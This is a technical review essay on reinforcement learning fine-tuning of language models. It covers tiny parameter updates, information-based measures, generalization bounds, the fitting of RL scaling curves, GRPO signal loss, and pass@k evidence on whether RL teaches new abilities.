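Kulkarni and colleagues' results for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, suggest that some of the gain comes from making the model choose its most probable tokens more often. A model can pick each token at random according to its probabilities, or always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. Before training, the base model got 64.9 percent of GSM8K right with random sampling and 88.0 percent with greedy decoding. When they used GRPO to train four numbers on a different set of maths problems, the sampled score rose by 8.4 points and the greedy score fell by 1.1. With 16 numbers,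 the sampled score rose by 14.8 points and the greedy score by 0.7.

The updates had mostly narrowed the gap between the model's random answers and its most probable ones. Switching the untrained model to greedy decoding raises the score by 23.1 points, more than the updates did. Other gains did not come from narrowing this gap. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version with extra mathematical training, training four numbers raised the greedy score by 9.1 points, from 68.8.

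### Why rewards may need less room than examples

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score much less than reinforcement learning did with the same small updates. It raised the score from 76 percent to 83 percent with 13 trained numbers and to 84 percent with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs an update 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

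Their explanation starts from the amount of information in the training signal. If a model gets 76 percent of its attempts right, learning whether an attempt succeeded gives 0.80 bits on average, so four attempts at a question give at most 3.2 bits. An example answer carries far more. If each token takes half a bit to encode using the model's predictions, a 150-token answer carries 75 bits.

Much of that information is about wording, such as whether the writer put "so" or "therefore". The SFT objective gives credit for predicting every token, so a small update has to use part of its capacity on wording. In RL, wording that makes no difference to the result is about as common in right attempts as in wrong ones, so its effects cancel over many attempts, while those of useful steps add up.

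This is still a hypothesis. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of information, because RL trained on the model's own attempts while SFT trained on answers from elsewhere. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently if it were trained on the model's own outputs.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give some evidence that the source of the text matters. They had a model write its own answers and used a better-trained teacher to score every token, which provides far more information than one reward per answer. With the same TinyLoRA update, this method reached 10 percent higher rewards on mathematics than RL did in the same number of steps. If a sparse signal were RL's main advantage, the richer signal should have done worse. However, their update had 3,984 numbers,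 so it could hold much more detail than one with 13.

With four numbers or fewer, training doesn't need gradients. Kulkarni and colleagues tried different settings of the numbers, scored each on 256 problems, and used a statistical model of the results to choose the next setting. This search matched or beat GRPO. When it optimised greedy answers directly, it overtook GRPO's final greedy score after about 2,000 attempts on average, while a typical GRPO run used 101,000. Both methods gained less than 3 points. Fine-tuning at this scale resembles prompt search, since both try candidates, score them and keep the best.

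### From a small update to a latent ability

It is tempting to conclude from these results that the model could already do the mathematics. The argument goes as follows:

1. Thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold at most 208 bits.
2. Everything else in the trained model comes from the starting model or from choices made before training, such as the random matrices.
3. A description of how to solve maths word problems, including the language and arithmetic, would take far more than 208 bits.
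4. The starting model must therefore have contained nearly everything that the trained model uses to solve them.
5. The starting model therefore already had the ability, and training only elicited it.

The argument is convincing up to the last step, but a model can contain all the parts of a skill without having the skill. Suppose a chess program looks only two moves ahead and plays badly. Raising that setting to twelve changes only a few bits and makes the program much stronger. The program already had the rules and the search procedure, but it would never have found its new moves at the old setting.

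A small update could change a language model in a similar way, for example by making it write out more steps. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and only the style had to change. They also suggest that learning to write longer answers may take few parameters. In their maths runs, larger updates tended to produce longer responses. Whether this counts as elicitation depends on how often the starting model already produced such answers, which repeated sampling can measure.

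Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may also have included problems like those in GSM8K. If so, the starting model already contained what it needed, but some of that may have been memorised solutions. Bringing those out would raise the score on familiar problems without making the model better at new ones.

Qwen models may also be unusual in how few trained numbers they need. Llama models needed about ten times as many to reach the same score, and barely improved with fewer than five. Kulkarni and colleagues found that updates of up to four numbers added at most 1.9 points for Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, while four numbers added 6.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500.

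But this is weak evidence that the other models lacked the ability, because their training problems were probably too hard. Early in training, these models succeeded in only 1 to 3 percent of attempts, compared with 42 percent for Qwen. In at least 90 percent of their groups of four attempts, all four got the same reward, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

### Measuring how much a model absorbs

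Counting the bits in an update shows how much it could hold at most. The excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues, which the first section introduced informally, estimates how much useful information the model actually absorbed:

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*).

Here ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode the right answer yᵢ to question xᵢ using the model as it was just before training on that example. L(θ*) is the average number of bits needed for a new example using the finished model, and n is the number of examples. In Donoway and colleagues' explanation, Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model. Alice sends Bob the answers one by one, and both train their copies on each answer as it arrives. The sum is the length of her whole message, and the last term is the length of a message encoding n new answers with the finished model. The difference is the information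 that has gone into the model.

One of their toy cases concerns a task made up of separate concepts. Suppose there are 100, each example is about one of them at random, and a single example is enough to learn a concept. An answer costs 10 bits if the concept is unknown and nothing if it is known. The probability that a given concept hasn't appeared after 100 examples is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. The expected cost of the 100 answers during training is

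10 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) = 634 bits.

The finished model still needs 3.66 bits on average for each new example, or 366 bits for 100 examples. The EDL is therefore 634 − 366 = 268 bits.

Suppose another model already knows all 100 concepts but not which of 1,024 conventions the answers follow. If each convention would give a different answer to the first example, that answer takes log₂ 1024 = 10 bits to encode and identifies the convention. Later answers take zero bits.

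| Examples | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example | Elicitation: total bits | Elicitation: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 268 | 2.7 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 180 | 541 | 3.0 | 10 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 961 | 1.9 | 10 | 0.02 |

When the model has to learn the concepts, the bits absorbed per example rise at first, because what it learns first helps with few new questions, then fall once it has seen most of the concepts. When it only has to find the convention, the bits per example fall from the start. Donoway and colleagues report the same two patterns in real Llama and Qwen models. They could also turn one pattern into the other by teaching a model multiplication beforehand, which cut the information needed for a related task by a factor of 10 to 100.

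EDL can't settle the argument about the 13 numbers, because it is defined only for supervised fine-tuning. It also measures how much better the model predicts answers, regardless of whether the improvement comes from a general method or a superficial pattern.

### Learning facts that follow from nothing else

Fine-tuning has little to elicit when the facts are arbitrary, because knowing some of them doesn't help with the others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give the identifiers of biological terms catalogued in the Gene Ontology. For example, "mitochondrion" has the identifier GO:0005739, which no one could work out from a knowledge of biology.

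The model was trained on 400 terms, and another 400 were held back, of which it already knew 21. Over 20 passes through the training data, it answered only 22 of the other 379 held-back terms correctly at any point. Most of these were terms the model half knew, meaning the right identifier had appeared at least once in 50 sampled answers before training. About 40 of the held-back terms met this condition. The model came to answer them correctly at roughly 14 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for how often the terms and identifiers appear in the literature. With so few successes, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 4 to 43.

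Training on the facts themselves worked much better. On 800 terms from a second catalogue, the Human Phenotype Ontology, accuracy rose from 2.8 to 71.9 percent. The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a term it half knew and 11.4 to learn one it didn't know. Of the 43 Gene Ontology terms it got right at the start, it later got 24 wrong at least once, though the risk was much lower for terms in the training set.

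The Gene Ontology has 39,354 terms, so specifying one identifier takes about 15.3 bits if all are equally likely under the model. A 208-bit (26-byte) update could therefore store at most 13 identifiers. An update of the same size can raise a maths score by several points because it does not have to store the solutions.

### What a small update guarantees

A small update also makes overfitting less likely. There are fewer possible updates of that size, so it is less likely that one of them fits the training questions by luck. Zhu and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ,

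accuracy on new questions ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ),

where C is the length of the update in bits, m the number of training questions and n the number of attempts at each.

For 208 bits, 7,500 questions, 64 attempts at each and a 5 percent risk, the formula subtracts 11.6 points. A model that scored 91 percent on the training questions would then be guaranteed about 79 percent on new questions of the same kind. For a rank-1 LoRA with 2.5 million 16-bit numbers, the formula subtracts more than 4,000 points, so it gives no guarantee.

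Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by RL with ordinary LoRA, then trained a TinyLoRA version of the same 4-billion-parameter model to match it. They rounded each of its 3,984 trained numbers to one of five values, which shrank the update to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The formula counts only the final update, so the teacher could be any size. In four fields, each with between 440,000 and 2.5 million training questions, the guaranteed scores were 6 to 11 points below the measured scores and 9 to 51 points above the starting model's. The largest gain was in writing database queries, where the starting model scored only about 5 percent. Those answers had to follow a strict format, so part of the gain may come from learning it.

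Zhu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that training gave the model new capabilities. The guarantee supports only the claim that the improvement carries over to new questions of the same kind, which would also be true if training had brought out an ability the model already had. It also assumes that the starting model was chosen independently of the training questions. If pretraining had included those questions with their answers, the model could score well on them without any update, and the formula would wrongly imply a similar score on new ones. Such overlap is hard to rule out for public maths problems.

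## How reinforcement learning gains level off as compute grows

Reinforcement learning usually raises a score quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one Nvidia GB200 chip) to study this slowdown. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, and another took about 50,000 on the larger Llama-4 Scout. For comparison, they put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 GPU-hours on older chips, or 3.75 percent of the computation used to pretrain the model.

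The researchers wanted to predict the later part of a run from the earlier part, so they could compare training recipes without running each one in full. The questions came from a collection of 53,000 maths problems whose answers a program can check. They held back 1,000 of these, and after every 100 training steps the model attempted each held-back problem sixteen times. The score is the share of attempts that were right.

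### The fitted curve

The curve that Khatri and colleagues fit to these scores is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

- C is the computation spent on RL so far, and R(C) is the score at that point.
- R₀ is the score before RL.
- A is the plateau, the score that the curve approaches as C grows without limit.
- C_mid is the computation at which the run has made half of its eventual gain.
- B sets how steeply the score climbs around that midpoint.

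Suppose R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000. After 1,000 units of compute, the gain is 0.40/2, so the score is 0.40. After 10,000 units, the gain is 0.40/1.1, so the score is 0.564. After 100,000 units, the gain is 0.40/1.01, so the score is 0.596. The first 1,000 units add 20 points, and the last 90,000 add about 3. If B were 2, the run would reach 0.596 at 10,000 units.

When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula is close to A − (A − R₀) · (C_mid/C)^B. Each tenfold increase in compute then divides the remaining gap to A by 10^B.

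### Leading early and finishing lower

A recipe can have a high plateau and still be slow to approach it. Suppose a second recipe also starts at 0.20 with B = 1, but has a plateau of 0.70 and a C_mid of 5,000:

| Compute | First recipe (A = 0.60, C_mid = 1,000) | Second recipe (A = 0.70, C_mid = 5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.283 |
| 10,000 | 0.564 | 0.533 |
| 15,000 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
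| 100,000 | 0.596 | 0.676 |

Anyone who compared the two at 10,000 units would pick the first recipe and end up 8 points lower at 100,000.

Khatri and colleagues saw this happen when they changed the length limit on the model's answers. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the fitted plateau was 0.610 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the plateau was 0.645 and C_mid was 11,272 GPU-hours. According to these curves, after 8,000 GPU-hours the run with the shorter limit has made 90 percent of its eventual gain and the run with the longer limit only 34 percent. By 50,000 GPU-hours, the run with the longer limit is ahead.

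Larger batches had a similar effect. Increasing the batch from 768 to 2,048 attempts per update slowed early progress but raised the fitted plateau from 0.610 to 0.645. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving while the score on the held-back problems was still rising.

### How well early scores predicted later ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. For Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the scores up to 45,000. Most fits left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the score rises almost in a straight line and gives little information about the curve's later shape.

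Three repeats of the same recipe gave plateaus that varied by at most 0.015, which is the basis for the error margin of 0.02. This margin covers chance differences between runs, but not errors from fitting the wrong shape of curve. For the longest run, a power law, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant, put the plateau at 1.0, a perfect score, when fitted to the scores between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. Leaving out everything before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that estimate to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

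That is good evidence that the S-shaped curve fits this run better than the power law. But it took a very long run, and a shorter one would not have shown which curve fit better. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same curve to a model that learns to prove theorems. The fitted plateau moved by only 1.1 percent when the researchers dropped parts of the data, but they still treat it as a supplement to long runs because nobody can observe the true limit.

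### What moved the plateau and what only changed the speed

Khatri and colleagues first tested changes one at a time on a recipe much like GRPO, in runs of about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Finally, they undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The two rounds of tests gave different answers:

| Change | In the starting recipe | In the final recipe |
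|---|---|---|
| Higher numerical precision in the last layer | plateau rises from 0.52 to 0.61 | little effect on the 8-billion-parameter model, some benefit on Scout |
| A newer loss function (CISPO) | much higher plateau | similar plateau, reached faster |
| Producing new attempts while training continues | slightly higher plateau, much faster | similar plateau, reached faster |
| Longer answers | not tested | plateau rises from 0.610 to 0.645, more slowly |
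| Larger batches | not tested | plateau rises from 0.610 to 0.645, more slowly |
| Larger model (Scout) | not tested | plateau rises from 0.610 to 0.710 |

GRPO's clipping rule can drop a token from the update if its probability has changed a lot since the model wrote the attempt, while the CISPO loss keeps the token but limits its weight. Low precision makes these probabilities less accurate, which may be why it hurt performance so much in the starting recipe and so little once CISPO was in place.

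When Khatri and colleagues undid the choices in the final recipe one by one, every plateau stayed within the 0.02 margin. The precision fix's 9-point gain therefore came from repairing a weakness that other changes could also make harmless, not from raising a fixed limit of the 8-billion-parameter model.

The gains from longer answers and larger batches are only moderately certain. Each raised the fitted plateau by 0.035, which is more than the error margin. But the plateau was also 0.025 lower with eight attempts per question than with the usual sixteen, and Khatri and colleagues don't consider that difference a real effect. Longer answers and larger batches also improved results on outside tests, which makes their gains more convincing than the fitted numbers alone would. Alternating RL with prompt search can also raise a fitted plateau.

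Some runs broke down before levelling off. The GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as a growing share of answers exceeded the length limit. In the researchers' experience, once 10 to 15 percent of answers exceeded the limit, training usually got worse and did not recover. A plateau fitted to the early part of such a run is a score the run would probably never reach.

### A straight line fits almost as well

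Many RL runs end while the score is still climbing. In that range, a simpler law often works:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref),

where b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Every doubling of compute then adds the same number of points. The S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so the two laws are hard to tell apart there. In the first worked example, the score is 0.333 at 500 units, 0.400 at 1,000 and 0.467 at 2,000, a rise of 0.067 for each doubling. A line through these points predicts 0.667 at 16,000 units, when the curve gives 0.576, and a perfect score at 512,000.

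Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws on Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on maths problems and another on maths and programming problems, using GRPO for 200 steps. On AIME 2024, the S-shaped curve explained 98.1 percent of the variance in the maths-only copy's scores, and the straight line 98.2 percent. They then continued both runs to step 350. Because the answers had also grown longer, this brought the total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps.

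Over the extra steps, the maths run stayed closer to the straight line. Scores in the run with programming problems began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated them. Both laws predicted the maths benchmarks well up to about twice the compute, but were less reliable for programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on held-back problems of the same kind as the training problems, which is an easier test.

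Cheng and colleagues sometimes fitted very different plateaus to the same data, depending on how they measured compute. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the second copy had a fitted plateau of 48.5 percent when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they measured it in training steps. The model had scored 36.7 percent at step 200, so it had either about 12 points left to gain or about 1. For the maths run on MATH-500, the best fit put the plateau at 100 percent, the highest value they allowed. Some of the other plateaus barely changed with the unit of compute, but Cheng and colleagues warn against reading any of them as a long-run limit.

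They also prove that both laws are good approximations over a short range in a simplified model of RL, where training on a single question makes successful strategies from a fixed list more likely. The proof helps explain why two different laws can fit the same scores, but it doesn't show which will hold once training goes beyond that range.

### Predicting the score after RL from pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) encountered the same difficulty with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games and fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. They then applied RL on chess puzzles, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and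 680 million parameters.

Only the 20-million-parameter runs came close enough to levelling off for Shen and colleagues to estimate their plateaus. They estimate that the larger models would need about ten times as much RL compute per run. Although the ten small models were all the same size, their fitted plateaus ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. Those with lower pretraining loss, meaning that they predicted moves in unseen human games better, generally had higher plateaus. A model's headroom therefore depends on what it learned in pretraining as well as on its number of parameters.

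For the other sizes, they used the straight-line law and compared the models' scores at equal amounts of RL compute. Pretraining loss predicted the order of these scores well. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Models that had seen more pretraining data tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

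To test this as a forecast, they left out one run at a time and predicted its scores from the other 35. The typical error was about 0.01 when they knew the left-out model's pretraining loss, and 0.02 when they estimated that loss from the model's size and amount of data. When they left out all the runs of one model size at a time, the typical error was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the 680-million-parameter models. Predictions for models larger than any in the data are probably at least that uncertain.

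It is unclear how far the result applies to ordinary language models. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and each puzzle has a single accepted solution. The largest model in the RL analysis is also more than a thousand times smaller than today's leading models. Shen and colleagues made one check outside chess, with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mainly on mathematical text. They ran RL from versions saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, and the versions with lower loss again reached higher scores. This supports the link between loss and later scores for one model on one mixture of text, but it doesn't show whether loss predicts which model will score higher when models differ in size or pretraining data.

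*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) covers much larger language models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on maths. Larger models learned more from the same RL compute, but the advantage of extra size shrank. At first the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one, because it could train for more steps on the same compute.

The score just before RL can be a misleading guide to the score after it. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) describes Qwen3 models for which more supervised fine-tuning substantially raised the score before RL (R₀) but left the score after RL unchanged, so RL added less. Repeating the same fine-tuning examples sometimes lowered the final score. The chance of success within several attempts may be a better guide, as *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that it generally rose and fell with the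 results after RL.

### Groups that teach nothing

GRPO can also stall because its questions stop producing a training signal. When all the attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the scores don't change the model. Any penalty for drifting from the reference model still applies, so these attempts can only pull the model back towards its old behaviour.

These groups become common when a question is very easy or very hard for the model. At a success rate of 50 percent, 99 percent of groups of eight contain both a success and a failure. The share falls to 57 percent at a success rate of 90 percent and to 8 percent at 99 percent. It is also 8 percent at a success rate of 1 percent, but the loss matters more there because the model has much more room to improve on that question. On a question it almost always gets right, the model has little left to learn except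 what might help with other questions.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that 28 to 45 percent of groups gave no signal when they trained Qwen2.5 models on maths. Across 245 runs, the share of such groups early in training explained 62 percent of the variance in final accuracy. Some of that link probably comes from the choice of models and questions, since a weak model on hard questions will have many groups with no signal and a low final score. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found the same problem in models that operate phone screens. Advantages drifted towards zero during training, most of all on tasks where nearly every attempt succeeded.

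Khatri and colleagues addressed this by leaving such groups out of each update and no longer using questions once the model got at least 90 percent of attempts right. Both changes raised the plateau of their starting recipe. They leave more compute for questions the model can still learn from, but fewer of these remain as the model improves.

### Getting a signal back from solved questions

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models using questions they could already answer. They selected about 4,300 maths problems that the starting model had solved in all of eight attempts, and trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on those alone. In their most successful method, they asked the model to write wrong solutions on purpose and used two of these in place of two of the eight ordinary attempts. If the other six attempts were right, each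 right one had an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

These are average scores over eight tests of maths, reasoning and instruction following:

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| GRPO with deliberately wrong solutions | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| GRPO with right solutions given a wrong final answer | 27.70 | 33.38 |
| GRPO with two imaginary scores of 0 | 29.15 | 32.90 |

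Plain GRPO still gained 3 points on the larger model, probably because the model still got some of the questions wrong occasionally. A question it answers correctly 90 percent of the time has a 43 percent chance of passing the eight-attempt filter, and some later groups of attempts will then include a failure.

Restoring the advantages alone was not enough. When Yang and colleagues replaced only the final answer of a right solution, training penalised the sound reasoning before it, and both models did worse than with plain GRPO. Adding two imaginary scores of zero to a group of eight successes brings the mean to 0.8 and gives every real attempt an advantage of 0.5. This reinforces all the attempts equally, without distinguishing the better ones, and the 4-billion-parameter model finished below its starting score.

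He and colleagues had reported gains of 4 to 6 points over GRPO from a similar method that also adds imaginary scores. They trained on problems of medium difficulty and added imaginary scores to groups of failures as well as successes. Either difference could explain their better results, but nobody has tested the two versions on the same problems.

The deliberately wrong solutions also helped when only some of the questions were already solved, adding 1.8 to 3.1 points over GRPO, but only 0.7 on Llama-3.1-8B. In a run that kept looking for newly solved questions, Yang and colleagues found another 443 by step 80, so the supply of these questions grows as the model improves.

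For Qwen3-4B, though, the gain over GRPO came from tests outside maths. Nearly half of it came from GPQA, a set of science questions on which plain GRPO had lowered the model's score. Its MATH-500 score stayed at 70.6 percent, and its average over the four maths tests fell slightly. The smaller, weaker model improved on all four, by an average of 2.9 points, so most of the evidence that training on solved maths problems can still improve maths performance comes from that model.

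## Whether fine-tuning goes beyond what the starting model could already do

RL can raise a model's average score by teaching it to solve new problems or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Either is possible both in runs long enough for the score to level off and in runs that train only thirteen parameters. To tell the two apart, researchers give the starting model many attempts at each problem and check whether it catches up with the trained model.

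### Counting a success in any of k attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2 percent success rate on a problem therefore has about a 73 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, because the chance that all 64 fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 0.27.

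Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers make n attempts at each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Putting c/n in place of p gives an estimate that is too low on average. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used the standard unbiased estimator instead,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

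averaged over the problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the formula gives the share of such choices that include a success. If one of four attempts is right, three of the six possible pairs include it, and pass@2 is 0.5. Using c/n would give 0.44.

A model trained with RL can outperform its base model when each gets one attempt per problem, yet do worse when each gets many. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems in 10 percent of attempts, and RL raises that rate to 90 percent on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other. Pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 percent, while pass@64 (the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, averaged over the problems) falls from 99.9 to 50 percent.

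### The base model catches up

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models that other groups had trained with RL with their base models on six sets of maths problems. The RL models were well ahead with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then usually overtook them. On Minerva Math, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Results on programming and on maths problems with images were similar.

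Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

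The crossover is less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH-500, models trained with each of the six RL methods it compared scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model at 256 attempts, though there was hardly any room to improve.

The paper also lists which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL model solved 20, including one the starting model never solved.

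### From catching up to "RL only sharpens"

Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without giving it new ones. The conclusion rests on four premises:

- If a model solves a problem at least once in a large but practical number of attempts, it already has the ability to solve it.
- Given that many attempts, the base model solves nearly everything the RL model solves.
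- The solutions that the RL model writes are ones the base model could plausibly have written.
- These training runs are representative of what RL can do.

The number of attempts that counts as practical is a choice, as it was for Li and Liu's "accessible support". Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if one answer in a thousand is right, even if nobody could pick it out without an answer key. RL may therefore be very useful even if the conclusion is right. Whether it is right depends first on what the rare successes are.

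### How many of the successes are guesses

Maths graders usually check only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it would get at least one correct answer on about 64 percent of problems. Real models don't guess uniformly, but one correct answer in 1,024 attempts is still weak evidence that a model can solve a problem.

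Guessing may also help the base model more, because its answers vary more. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* that Qwen3-4B-Base gave an average of 9.4 different final answers in 16 attempts at an AIME problem, compared with 8.0 after RL.

Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were lucky guesses. They read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems, which a model got right in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they asked the base model to answer without any reasoning and dropped the problems it occasionally got right. The curves for the remaining 18 of 30 problems looked much the same. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution for 5 of 6 and the RL model for 4 of 6.

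These checks are reassuring, but the numbers are small, and calling some of the solutions "sound" is generous. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues reproduce as correct contains two arithmetic mistakes. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and later gets 805 instead of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel when it subtracts one from the other, and the final answer is right. The model used a correct method rather than just guessing, but it also needed luck to reach the right answer.

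The programming results are stronger evidence because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the starting models caught up with the fine-tuned ones on these tests too. Guessing probably inflates the maths scores at large k but doesn't explain the crossover.

### A few unlikely words

Yue and colleagues tested whether the base model could have written the RL model's solutions by measuring the perplexity of those solutions under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. The RL model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the base model's most typical ones, but the test used only two AIME problems.

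An average over tokens can also hide a few very unlikely choices. Suppose RL changes ten tokens in a 1,000-token solution, replacing tokens that had a probability near 1 under the base model with tokens that have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The average negative log-probability rises by 10 × 6.9 / 1,000 = 0.069, which raises the perplexity by only 7 percent. But the base model is 10³⁰ times less likely to write the changed solution than the original.

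The changes RL makes seem to be concentrated in a small share of tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, an RL method, which raised its average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's top choice wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4 percent of tokens. This hybrid scored 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from RL.

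Every hybrid solution began with "Alright", as the RL model's solutions usually do. Making the base model start with that word, with no other help, raised its score to 13.2 percent. The later choices raised the score more and were harder to imitate. Using the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7 percent. The RL model often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed places lowered the score to 4.5 percent.

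Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening directly, with a sampling method that favours whole solutions to which the base model already gives high probability, in effect raising their probabilities to the fourth power. This raised the MATH-500 score from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, far short of the 84.4 percent after RL, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. The output limit may explain part of the shortfall, because the method produced more solutions that never reached an answer. Still, the result suggests that RL favours correct answers rather than simply the base model's likeliest ones, and that the base model's probabilities are a poor guide to which answers are correct.

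None of this shows that RL created solutions the base model could never have written. The RL model's lead over the base model shrank from 8.6 points at 64 attempts to 4.6 at 128, and was gone at 256, where the scores were 61.4 and 61.6 percent. The RL model's solutions were also about twice as long, so 128 of its attempts used about as many tokens as 256 by the base model. In that comparison, the base model was 4.5 points ahead.

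The hybrid solved 67.5 percent of the problems within 256 attempts. Its lead over the RL model is probably real, but its lead over the base model could be chance. If the lead over the base model holds up, RL had taught the model useful choices, but their benefit didn't show in the RL model's own score over many attempts because RL had also made its answers less varied.

### More than copying its own correct answers

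If RL only makes correct answers more frequent, it should be possible to get the same result by collecting the base model's correct answers and fine-tuning on them. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared it with GRPO on puzzles that involve filtering and transforming a range of whole numbers. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA on the same problems. These are the scores on 300 new problems with greedy decoding:

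| Training problems | Base model | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 67.3 | 65.9 | 74.3 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 67.3 | 69.6 | 78.8 |
| 73 that the base model solved in 1 to 7 of 8 attempts | 67.3 | 66.9 | 77.8 |

On the easy and mixed sets, the methods had the same number of attempts, and Chaudhry tuned only the rejection-sampling runs. Choosing problems that the base model sometimes solved didn't help rejection sampling, so GRPO's lead doesn't come just from ignoring problems where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

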